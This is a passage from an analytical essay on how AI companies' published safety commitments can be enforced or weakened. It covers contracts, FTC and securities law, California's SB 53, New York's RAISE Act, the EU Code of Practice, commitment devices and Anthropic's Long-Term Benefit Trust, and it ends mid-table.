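Many contracts contain the phrase "successors and assigns", which readers could mistake for the third wording. The phrase refers to the parties. A successor is a company that takes over one of them, and an assign is someone to whom a party transfers its rights. Talk America was in roughly this position when it bought America Online's telephone business and took on its customers. If another company bought the maker of Heron 3, the phrase would help the customer hold the new owner to the promise about Heron 3. It wouldn't extend that promise to Wren, because a model isn't a party to the contract. A promise about a named model could therefore bind several owners in turn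 and still end when the model is retired.

### Microsoft's rights to models that OpenAI hasn't built

OpenAI has signed a contract that covers its future models. Under the current terms, which Microsoft (2026) summarised on 27 April, Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property "for models and products through 2032". The summary doesn't name any models, so the licence appears to cover whatever OpenAI develops before the end date. GPT-6 Astra came out more than four months after the announcement, and Microsoft didn't need a new agreement for the rights to it. eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors the company had access to OpenAI's frontier models until 2032 and planned to "fully exploit" that access.

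The companies had earlier tied these rights to a capability. In 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies, those that came before artificial general intelligence. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, only OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had arrived. If it did, Microsoft could keep using existing models but risked losing access to later ones.

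A clause like this needs a definition of AGI that both sides can apply. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the versions. The definition in OpenAI's Charter, which compares AI systems with human workers, is very hard to apply. According to documents reported in December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors.

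Microsoft and OpenAI changed their arrangement again in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and would include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. This research category included models meant only for internal use or research, but not model weights or architecture. The agreement therefore addressed unreleased models, which many safety promises omit.

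The expert panel is an example of an approach that Cullen O'Keefe explores in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* for agreements about advanced AI. The parties can't foresee the conditions under which such an agreement will matter, but they can set limits in advance and leave some decisions within those limits to people who will know more later.

The April 2026 terms rely much more on dates. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Two companies with excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake spent years trying to make a capability threshold work, then largely replaced it with fixed dates. Companies can't base safety promises entirely on dates, because a safeguard often has to depend on what a model can do. But a company could at least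 promise to maintain a safeguard until a fixed date, whatever models it releases in the meantime.

Even this contract changed quickly. In February 2026 OpenAI's *Continuing Microsoft partnership* confirmed that Microsoft's licence was exclusive, but a new deal in April ended that exclusivity. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to make the change, and the deal also freed Microsoft from paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. By contrast, OpenAI didn't need any outside party's agreement to remove its general promise to test fine-tuned models.

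### Founding promises and the three-year limit

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI tested promises that predate all of its models. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. He accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, and another founder, Greg Brockman, of turning it into a business and abandoning its original mission.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in California rejected Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI in about two hours. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jurors found only that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

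The judge dismissed Musk's claims that OpenAI had misused money he gave for a charitable purpose (breach of charitable trust) and had unfairly kept the benefit (unjust enrichment). Neither is a claim for breach of contract, so the case is only indirect evidence about how courts would treat a safety framework. In Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, stressed that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". Musk announced on 19 May that he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). The judge had suggested that an appeal would be difficult.

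The deadline for suing matters for promises about AI because companies often weaken them long before anyone is harmed. Suppose a company breaches a contract by ending its model testing in 2026, and an untested model causes damage in 2030. A customer who could have discovered the breach in 2026 may have lost the right to sue over it by then, though each later untested model might count as a new breach. If the company revised its promise silently, the deadline is less clear, because the customer can argue that there was no reasonable way to notice the change. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* suggests that Musk's appeal may also depend on when a reasonable person should have understood that OpenAI had changed. It also presents the case as a sign of how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's obligations. Even Musk, a founder of OpenAI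 and one of the world's richest people, didn't get a ruling on the promise itself.

### What a court could order

Winning such a case may not achieve much. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) examines this problem for a different kind of promise, proposing that AI companies commit in advance to donating a large share of any extraordinarily large profits from AI. Like a safety framework, this clause would matter most after technical progress that nobody can foresee in detail, when keeping the promise had become very expensive.

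"The Windfall Clause" concludes that American corporate law would probably allow directors to sign a commitment to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI, since courts generally respect directors' honest and informed decisions and allow reasonable donations. To make the commitment enforceable, it suggests promising the money to a few identifiable recipients, or even just one. If a company owed the money to humanity in general, millions of people would each have little reason to sue and would find it hard to organise. A single recipient would have a clear right to the money and a strong reason to pay for lawyers. Naming specific recipients would also help make safety promises enforceable, since their benefits are usually spread thinly across the public.

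Jan Leike, who later co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, doubted that this would be enough. In a 2020 critique published as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, he argued that a company making $11 trillion in a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for that year alone. He compared this to the way large internet companies avoid taxes.

A forum post by a law student, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, raises a different objection, arguing that damages under English law would not compensate the recipient adequately. Courts normally award damages to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. The contract could set out how to calculate the damages instead, but a court might strike that out as a penalty, a sum designed to punish a breach and out of proportion to the interest it protects.

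If a company breaks a promise to a customer by supplying an untested model and nothing goes wrong, the customer has lost almost nothing, so the damages in a lawsuit would be close to zero. The contract could require the company to pay, say, $5 million for each untested model, but the customer would have to defend that figure as reasonable. A court could instead order the company to run the test, but courts are often reluctant to supervise technical work. To prevent any harm, the customer would also have to learn about the missing test before the model's release.

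The size of the damages affects whether a company keeps its promise. In the earlier example, a company lost 10 for each week of delay and 100 in public trust if it went back on its word. Now suppose that breaking the promise also exposes it to damages L, with probability p of having to pay them. It will keep the promise if

cost of delay < 100 + p × L

If a customer had an even chance of winning back a subscription fee of 50 in court, the right-hand side would rise only to 125, and the company would accept a delay of about twelve weeks instead of ten. For the company to accept a year's delay, which costs 520, p × L would have to exceed 420. At the same odds, that would require damages of more than 840, far more than a refund. The smoke ball company had put £1,000 in a bank before anyone caught influenza. An AI company could similarly place a large sum with an independent holder, who would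 pay it out if the company released a model without the promised test. The contract would still have to satisfy the rule against penalties, but the customer would not have to collect the money from an unwilling company.

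## How regulators and statutes hold a company to its published policy

A customer who sues an AI company over a missing safety test needs a contract that covers the test and usually a loss to claim. A regulator can often act without either. Regulators' oldest powers cover false claims to customers or investors. California has gone further since January 2026 by requiring the largest AI developers to follow a safety framework, though they write it themselves.

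### Broken claims and the Federal Trade Commission

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a 1983 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety matter. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

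A company might tell customers on its website that outside experts test every new model, then release one without the test. The FTC would have a fairly simple case, because the claim is false and people are paying for the model. The case would be harder if the company had changed the claim the day before the release.

In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading course, over a change to its privacy policy. Gateway had promised not to sell or rent customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting the information to marketers, then revised the policy to allow this and applied the new version to information it had collected under the old one. The FTC alleged that the original claim had become false, that applying the revised policy retroactively was itself unfair, and that Gateway had deceived customers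 by not notifying them of the change as it had promised. Gateway settled, gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals, and agreed not to apply a material change to information it already held unless the customer opted in.

FTC staff applied similar reasoning to AI companies in guidance from February 2024. They warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it adopts looser data practices, such as training AI on customers' data, and tells people only through a quiet, retroactive amendment to its terms or privacy policy.

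This reasoning fits data promises because customers have already handed over their data under the old terms. Promises about future models seldom work that way. If a company openly drops a testing rule in March and releases an untested model in June, nobody bought the June model under the old rule. The company's claim was true while the rule was in force, and customers who dislike the change can leave. A clearly announced change that applies only to future models is therefore hard to attack as deceptive. The FTC would probably have its best case if customers paid for a year in January, partly because of the testing promise, and the company then moved them to the June model without telling them.

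The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5, and individuals can't sue under it. The FTC usually gets an order instead, with penalties if the company later breaks it. These orders commonly last 20 years and bind the company regardless of what it sells. An order that forbade an AI company from misstating its safety testing would cover every model the company released in that time, and the company couldn't change the order on its own.

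### What Anthropic tells investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must give US regulators before it sells shares to the public. On the cover, the company describes its legal form as consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thought the filing still played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic was much more specific in its amended filing of 10 November, where it disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

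People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over an untrue statement of material fact in the registration statement, and don't have to show that the company knew it was untrue. For most other public statements, investors must prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the statement caused their loss. In both cases, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Congress protects many forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but not those made in initial public offerings.

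Courts distinguish between statements of fact and statements of aspiration. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders, whose chief executive had broken the ethics code the company promoted, because the court considered such codes aspirational. In 2012 a federal court in West Virginia allowed a suit by investors in the coal company Massey Energy to proceed. Massey had made statements about its safety record before an explosion killed 29 miners, and investors could compare those statements with its actual record of accidents and violations.

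Anthropic's "commitment" to safety resembles the ethics code, while a statement that the company has or hasn't crossed a threshold is more like Massey's safety record. If a company falsely told investors that it tested every frontier model before release, those investors could have a claim. If it sincerely said that it intended to keep testing, changing its policy the next year wouldn't make the earlier statement false.

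A listed company has to file reports every quarter. If it discusses its safety policy in those reports, it must describe the policy accurately each time, which makes it riskier to change the policy without saying so.

Investors' interests also differ from the public's. They can recover money only if they lost some, so a dangerous release that raises the share price gives them nothing to sue over. They could even sue a company for hiding a safety measure, if it had already decided on an expensive delay when it told investors otherwise. A company can still change its mind after a filing, as Anthropic seems to have done when it delayed its next model without waiting for its rivals.

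### California's SB 53

Deception and securities law require a company to tell the truth about any safety policy it has. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires a company to have such a policy. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies most fully to companies that train frontier models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

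Under this law, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes operations used for fine-tuning and other material modifications of an earlier model. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law covers the resulting model. It's less clear that the law covers a small model trained to imitate a large one. On a natural reading, the large model's training doesn't count towards the small model's total, even if much of the small model's ability comes from that training.

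SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that applies to its frontier models. Because the requirement covers frontier models as a class, the company can't answer a complaint about a new model by saying that it wrote the framework for the last one. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators and the risks of internal use, but SB 53 doesn't set the thresholds or the safeguards.

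A company must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A large developer must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside involvement, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. A system card containing this information is enough. The company decides what counts as a substantial modification, but it must explain in the framework how it decides, and it can be held to that published test if it calls a major update minor.

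SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to selected partners would seem to qualify, because they were to use the model to find flaws in their software. Under SB 53, it wouldn't matter whether that release was "public", the central word in the dispute over Anthropic's own policy. The law also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models that only their staff use. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule, and the public doesn't see them.

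Under SB 53, a company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text within 30 days and explain why it made the change. It doesn't have to list the commitments that changed. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification". Zhu found no drop in unannounced changes after the law took effect.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in earlier drafts. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, by Mowshowitz's figures. If delaying a model for a week cost the company just 1 per cent of that week's revenue, it would lose nearly $13 million. A series of violations could cost more than $1 million, but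 SB 53 doesn't specify whether an untested model that stays on sale for a month counts as one violation or thirty.

The Attorney General may have trouble finding out that a company skipped a test. SB 53 helps by protecting employees who work on serious safety risks when they report a suspected violation, and by requiring large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Even if someone reports a violation, no independent body can settle the matter before the model's release, as Gallagher noted about the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

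SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer, so a government contract could exempt a specialised model from a duty that still applies to a related commercial model.

The definition of a frontier model may also change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update it to keep up with the frontier. A fixed training-compute threshold covers more models as training runs grow. If the legislature raised the threshold, new models below it would not need a framework or a transparency report, even if they were more capable than the models the law covered in 2026.

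### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden a large developer to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company couldn't have avoided that rule by rewriting its own policy, because the rule didn't depend on the policy.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law, which requires a company to publish a framework and follow it. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Companies must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee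 the companies. The amended act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

The change fits a wider pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk, regardless of what the company has promised. The act presumes such risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

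The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them only since 2 August 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge. A fine can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, 3 per cent of annual turnover would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

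Signatories to the Code must review their safety frameworks at least once a year. As Zhu explains, each update needs a changelog that states how and why the framework changed, and the company must send the update to the Commission's AI Office within five business days, so the Office can compare the old and new texts soon after a change. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its framework under the Code, so it could revise details in the full document without the public seeing the change.

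The European rules also define when a changed model counts as new. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the Code, quotes the Commission's guidelines, under which a model's life begins with its large pretraining run and whatever the provider later develops from that run remains the same model. Google's framework has a similar definition, but the consequence is different in Europe, where the provider must assess and mitigate risk throughout the model's life and so can't avoid the duty by arguing that an update is only a new version of an old model. METR's template calls for a full assessment before a model goes on the market and again whenever its capabilities, uses or safeguards change materially.

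The Code makes some exceptions for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model already on the market. For instance, a company can skip the regular six-month assessment of such a model and doesn't have to give outside evaluators access to it. To qualify, the model must present no materially different ways of causing harm, score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on the relevant benchmarks, and have no known differences that are likely to increase the risk.

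This exception suits a cheaper version of an existing model, but a substantially stronger successor shouldn't qualify. The reference model must normally have gone through a full assessment itself, so a company can't make a series of small improvements and compare each model only with the one before. Some of the triggers that companies have written for themselves would allow this.

### Weakening the document and then complying with it

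A duty to follow a published framework requires a company to do only what the framework says. If a company deletes its framework's requirement for an outside test of every new model, it can release a stronger model without the test and still meet that duty.

| Law | Does the release break it? |
|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | Only if the company misled customers, for example by continuing to advertise the test |
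| SB 53 | No, if the company publishes the change and a justification in time |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Yes, if the release created an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Probably not, on terms similar to California's |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, because the Code itself calls for outside evaluation of most stronger models |

California's 30-day period makes this problem worse. Suppose the company approves the deletion on 1 June, releases the model on 2 June and publishes the new framework on 30 June. The company could argue that the new version was already in force on 2 June, since a duty to publish a modification "within 30 days" implies that the modification can take effect before it is published. The Attorney General could reply that a company must obey the framework the public can read. I think that reply is stronger, because otherwise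 nobody could check compliance on the day of a release, but the wording leaves room for dispute.

The company has to publish its transparency report by 2 June and describe the steps it took under its framework, so a careful outside reader might notice the missing test. SB 53 allows a company to promise less in its framework, but not to abandon the framework altogether, leave out one of the ten subjects or lie about its compliance.

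European law is stronger here, but it has a similar gap. METR notes in its template that the Code does not prescribe risk tiers or the safeguards for each tier. A company could therefore raise a threshold just before a new model reached it, and the AI Office would have to show that the remaining safeguards were inadequate.

Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that by formalising existing transparency practices, SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". Under the law, a company can still abandon a commitment if it publishes the change and gives a reason.

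### Two sets of documents

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for these laws and kept their better-known policies voluntary. Anthropic completed its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework followed in May 2026.

Gallagher accuses Anthropic of minimising its legal promises. She says that its compliance framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the detailed commitments remain in a policy that the law doesn't enforce. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because the company designed it to be easy to comply with.

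Anthropic explains the division by saying it wants its Responsible Scaling Policy to reflect what it believes best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. OpenAI gives a similar reason and adds that its Preparedness Framework defines catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal computing thresholds. A reasonable argument for the division is that if every ambitious sentence could lead to a penalty, a company's lawyers would remove those sentences, and the public would learn less about the company's plans.

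But when Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it described its Responsible Scaling Policy and other companies' similar practices, and then wrote that "all covered models will be legally held to this standard". Readers could easily have concluded that the law would make the policy itself enforceable. Five months later, Anthropic removed the policy's commitment to pause. If SB 53 applies only to the compliance framework, it did not require Anthropic to justify that change.

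The legal document also tends to follow the voluntary one. According to the changelog that Zhu reproduces, Anthropic changed the threshold for automated AI research in its voluntary policy and revised its compliance framework to match 16 days later, on 24 July 2026. After an earlier change to that threshold, on 2 April, it took 67 days to revise the legal version. Anthropic released Mythos Preview during those 67 days, when the two documents may have defined the same danger differently.

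Anthropic's voluntary policy used to describe the security audits it expected, including tests by "expert red-teamers who are industry-renowned". Version 3.0 dropped this passage. Zhu found its nearest counterpart in Anthropic's compliance framework. The statement there, that Anthropic's security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed", has legal force but omits most of the earlier detail.

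OpenAI's legal document contains at least one firm rule, which is that the company will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce it. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and promises only that it "may" seek advice from outside experts. It must present material changes to the document to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, and publish them with reasons within 30 days.

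SB 53 partly covers the voluntary policies. It forbids a developer to make materially false statements about its "management of catastrophic risk", whether or not they concern the compliance framework. Anthropic could break the law by falsely claiming to have followed its Responsible Scaling Policy, even though failing to follow the policy would not by itself be a violation.

A bolder argument is that the voluntary policies are themselves legal frameworks. SB 53 defines a framework as documented "technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Preparedness Framework fits that definition quite well. OpenAI also writes that its two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". But the law requires only "a" framework, and each company has identified which document is its framework. A court would probably accept the company's choice unless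 that document did not adequately cover the ten required subjects.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

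These commitments concern the company, so they don't expire when it replaces a model. Their value for later models depends on what the auditors check. If the standards require certain controls before every release, an auditor can compare each new model with a rule that the company didn't write. An audit that checks only against the company's current policy would not catch a promise that the company had weakened in that policy.

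Gallagher suggests a model from accounting. An independent board, supervised by a federal regulator, writes the rules for American companies' accounts, and auditors check the accounts against those rules. She acknowledges that the policy writer Dean Ball considers SB 53's flexibility a strength, because AI is changing too fast for legislators to set good technical standards. An expert board could revise its rules more quickly than a legislature, and a company couldn't revise them.

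Congress had three major AI proposals before it on 4 December 2026, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would address successor models most directly, since each new model that met the act's definition would need its own approval, whatever commitments the company had made or deleted. The act's effect would still depend heavily on how the regulator treated updates, because a company could try to present a new model as an update to one already approved. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal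 safety standards, so the regulator's power to block a model would matter more than any fixed rule.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This liability would apply to new models even if no one rewrote a policy to cover them. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A company that released a major model every 87 days, the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, would release about six in that time.

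## Governance arrangements that make a promise harder to undo

Even if a company is legally free to delete a safety rule, it can choose to make deletion difficult or impossible. For example, it can give an outside body a veto or deposit money that it will lose if it breaks its promise. Economists call such an arrangement a commitment device.

### Why a sensible promise becomes costly to keep

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that the best plan to announce may not be the best plan to carry out later, a problem known as time inconsistency. One of their examples is a flood plain where a government wants nobody to live. The government announces that it won't build dams there, but if people build houses anyway, it will prefer dams to flooded homes. People foresee this and build the houses. The government would have done better if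 it had been unable to change its mind.

A promise to pause a dangerous AI model has the same structure. Suppose the promise earns a company trust from customers and staff worth 3. Its next model has a one in five chance of being dangerous, and pausing a dangerous model would lose the company 10. The expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the promise is worth making. But when a dangerous model arrives, the company already has the 3. It would lose 10 by pausing and only 4 in reputation by breaking the promise, so it won't pause unless a further penalty exceeds 6. People who foresee this won't trust the company in the first place, so the company has a reason to want the penalty.

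After a rival releases a model, the company might lose 15 by pausing, because customers can leave for the rival's model, but only 2 by breaking its promise, because many people accept the rival's release as an excuse. The further penalty now has to exceed 13 to make pausing the better choice. A penalty of 7 that was large enough one month would be far too small the next, even though the company's own model had not changed.

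Thomas Schelling, another economist, studied how people protect themselves against choices they expect to regret. In *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice* (1984), he described a Denver clinic where cocaine addicts could write a letter confessing their drug use and leave it with the staff. A doctor might address it to the state medical board. If a later test found cocaine, the clinic mailed the letter. The patient could still take the drug, but the consequences would be much worse.

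Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up options when they bargain. Investors have little reason to press a company to drop a safeguard if its managers have no power to drop it.

### If a company wanted to drop its pause

Suppose a company has promised to pause whenever a model becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready. On 1 March it finds that the model it plans to release on 1 April is dangerous and that the safeguards will take a year. The managers would rather delete the promise than pause.

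If only the board can change a safety policy, managers have to persuade the directors to agree. But this may take only one meeting, and the directors face much the same commercial pressure as the managers. Anthropic's policy already required board approval when the company dropped its pause commitment in February 2026.

A duty to consult an outside body adds little, since the managers can listen to its objections and make the change the same day. A duty to get the body's consent is much stronger, because the body can refuse and keep the old rule in force. As a compromise, the company could agree to publish the body's opinion with every change. A published objection wouldn't block the change, but it would make the change more damaging to the company's reputation.

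With a 90-day notice period, a change announced on 1 March takes effect on 30 May, about two months after the planned release. If a year's pause costs the company 10, spread evenly, two months cost about 1.6. Adding the reputational loss of 4 gives 5.6, which is less than 10, so the company still does better by waiting and then breaking its promise. The notice period is useful mainly because it gives staff, customers and legislators time to object before the release.

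The company could instead judge every model by the policy in force when its training began. Deleting the promise in March would then not exempt a model that started training the previous autumn. To exempt a model, the company would have to delete the promise before training, when it doesn't yet know whether the model will be dangerous. At that point, deletion avoids an expected loss of only 2 but loses 4 in reputation, so the company keeps the promise.

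This rule deals with time inconsistency most directly, but it needs careful drafting. Outsiders rarely know when training began, so the company would have to register the date with an auditor or regulator. If "training" means the original pretraining run, the old policy would cover every model the company later built from that run. The company would also need to apply any stricter rule adopted in the meantime.

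A promise is harder to remove from a company's charter, the legal document that sets out its purpose and its shareholders' rights. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, changing the charter normally takes a board decision and a shareholder vote, and the charter can require a supermajority. The managers might not be able to finish this by 1 April. But shareholders bear much of the cost of a pause, so even a supermajority might vote to end it.

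A forfeitable bond, such as the deposit that could back a customer's contract, works like the letter at Schelling's clinic. The company would lose 7 by releasing the model without the safeguards, which is enough to deter it until a rival's release raises the necessary penalty above 13. Growth also weakens a fixed bond. Mowshowitz estimated that Anthropic's revenue grew 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, revenue would be 4.4 times as large after a year. If the cost of a pause grew with it, a bond that was just large enough at the start would soon be much too small. A bond set as a share of revenue would avoid this problem.

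A company can also make its promise to a public authority in return for something it needs, such as permission to restructure. Managers who later change the promise without the authority's agreement risk legal action. This works only if the authority wants the promise kept. In Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the government was trying to remove the company's limits.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

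Anthropic uses some of the weaker arrangements to protect its Responsible Scaling Policy. The board can amend the policy "in consultation with" the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it doesn't need the Trust's consent, and there is no notice period.

The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the trust had four members in October 2026: the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

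The trust's main power is to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. It has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Suppose the board dropped a safety rule and the company released a model the same day. The trust could replace directors and the new board could restore the rule, but the public would already have the model. The threat of removal could still deter directors who expected the trustees to object.

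The directors chosen by the trust were also not a majority that October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, lists seven board seats, four of which the trust could fill. One of these had been vacant since May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so his side would have won if the directors had split along those lines over a weaker policy. Directors don't have to vote with whoever elected them, but the trust could have removed the risk by filling the seat.

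Beyond the trust's right to be consulted, version 3.2 of the policy let it approve the outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports, request further reviews and receive regular briefings. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic generally is not allowed to stop them from publishing criticism.

Anthropic also needs the trust's explicit approval for a Risk Report if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to move forward. This analysis compares the danger from Anthropic's models with the danger that rivals' models already pose. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it dropped its pause commitment, and the trust can withhold approval when the company applies it to particular models. But the policy doesn't clearly require a release to wait for the report. The board could also delete the approval requirement after consulting the trust, even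 if the trust objected.

Shareholders may be able to remove the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, objected that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust on terms that Anthropic had not published. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter, calls this power a "kill switch" for a supermajority of investors.

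Fried and Reiter connect investors' kill switch over the trust to the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where an independent board kept authority over the social mission after Unilever bought the company. In their view, the board harmed investors and achieved the opposite of its mission. Investors in an AI company have reason to fear the same. But a kill switch weakens the trust as a commitment device, because investors have most reason to use it when the trust is blocking something profitable.

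The trust's design partly addresses this. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the shareholder supermajority required for an override grows over time because of the "increasing need for commitment" as the technology becomes more powerful, so the protection should be stronger for later models. Outsiders had trouble checking this, however. loops found no override in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October 2026.

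### Public benefit corporations and the stock market

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose named in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to building and running advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

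Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse a high takeover offer than directors of an ordinary corporation. In an interview for Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated the difference with Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter. He argued that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to control the company, their duties to shareholders would have required them to accept such a high price.

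In the worked example, this legal form lets directors accept a loss of 10 to protect the public but doesn't require it, because they could decide that staying competitive serves humanity better. It makes keeping a promise easier to defend but adds little to the penalty for breaking it. Another expert, Sarah Kreps, told Ortutay that the "real test" will come if public benefit becomes costly.

Before its stock market listing, Anthropic set out five classes of shares in its October 2026 filing.

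| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
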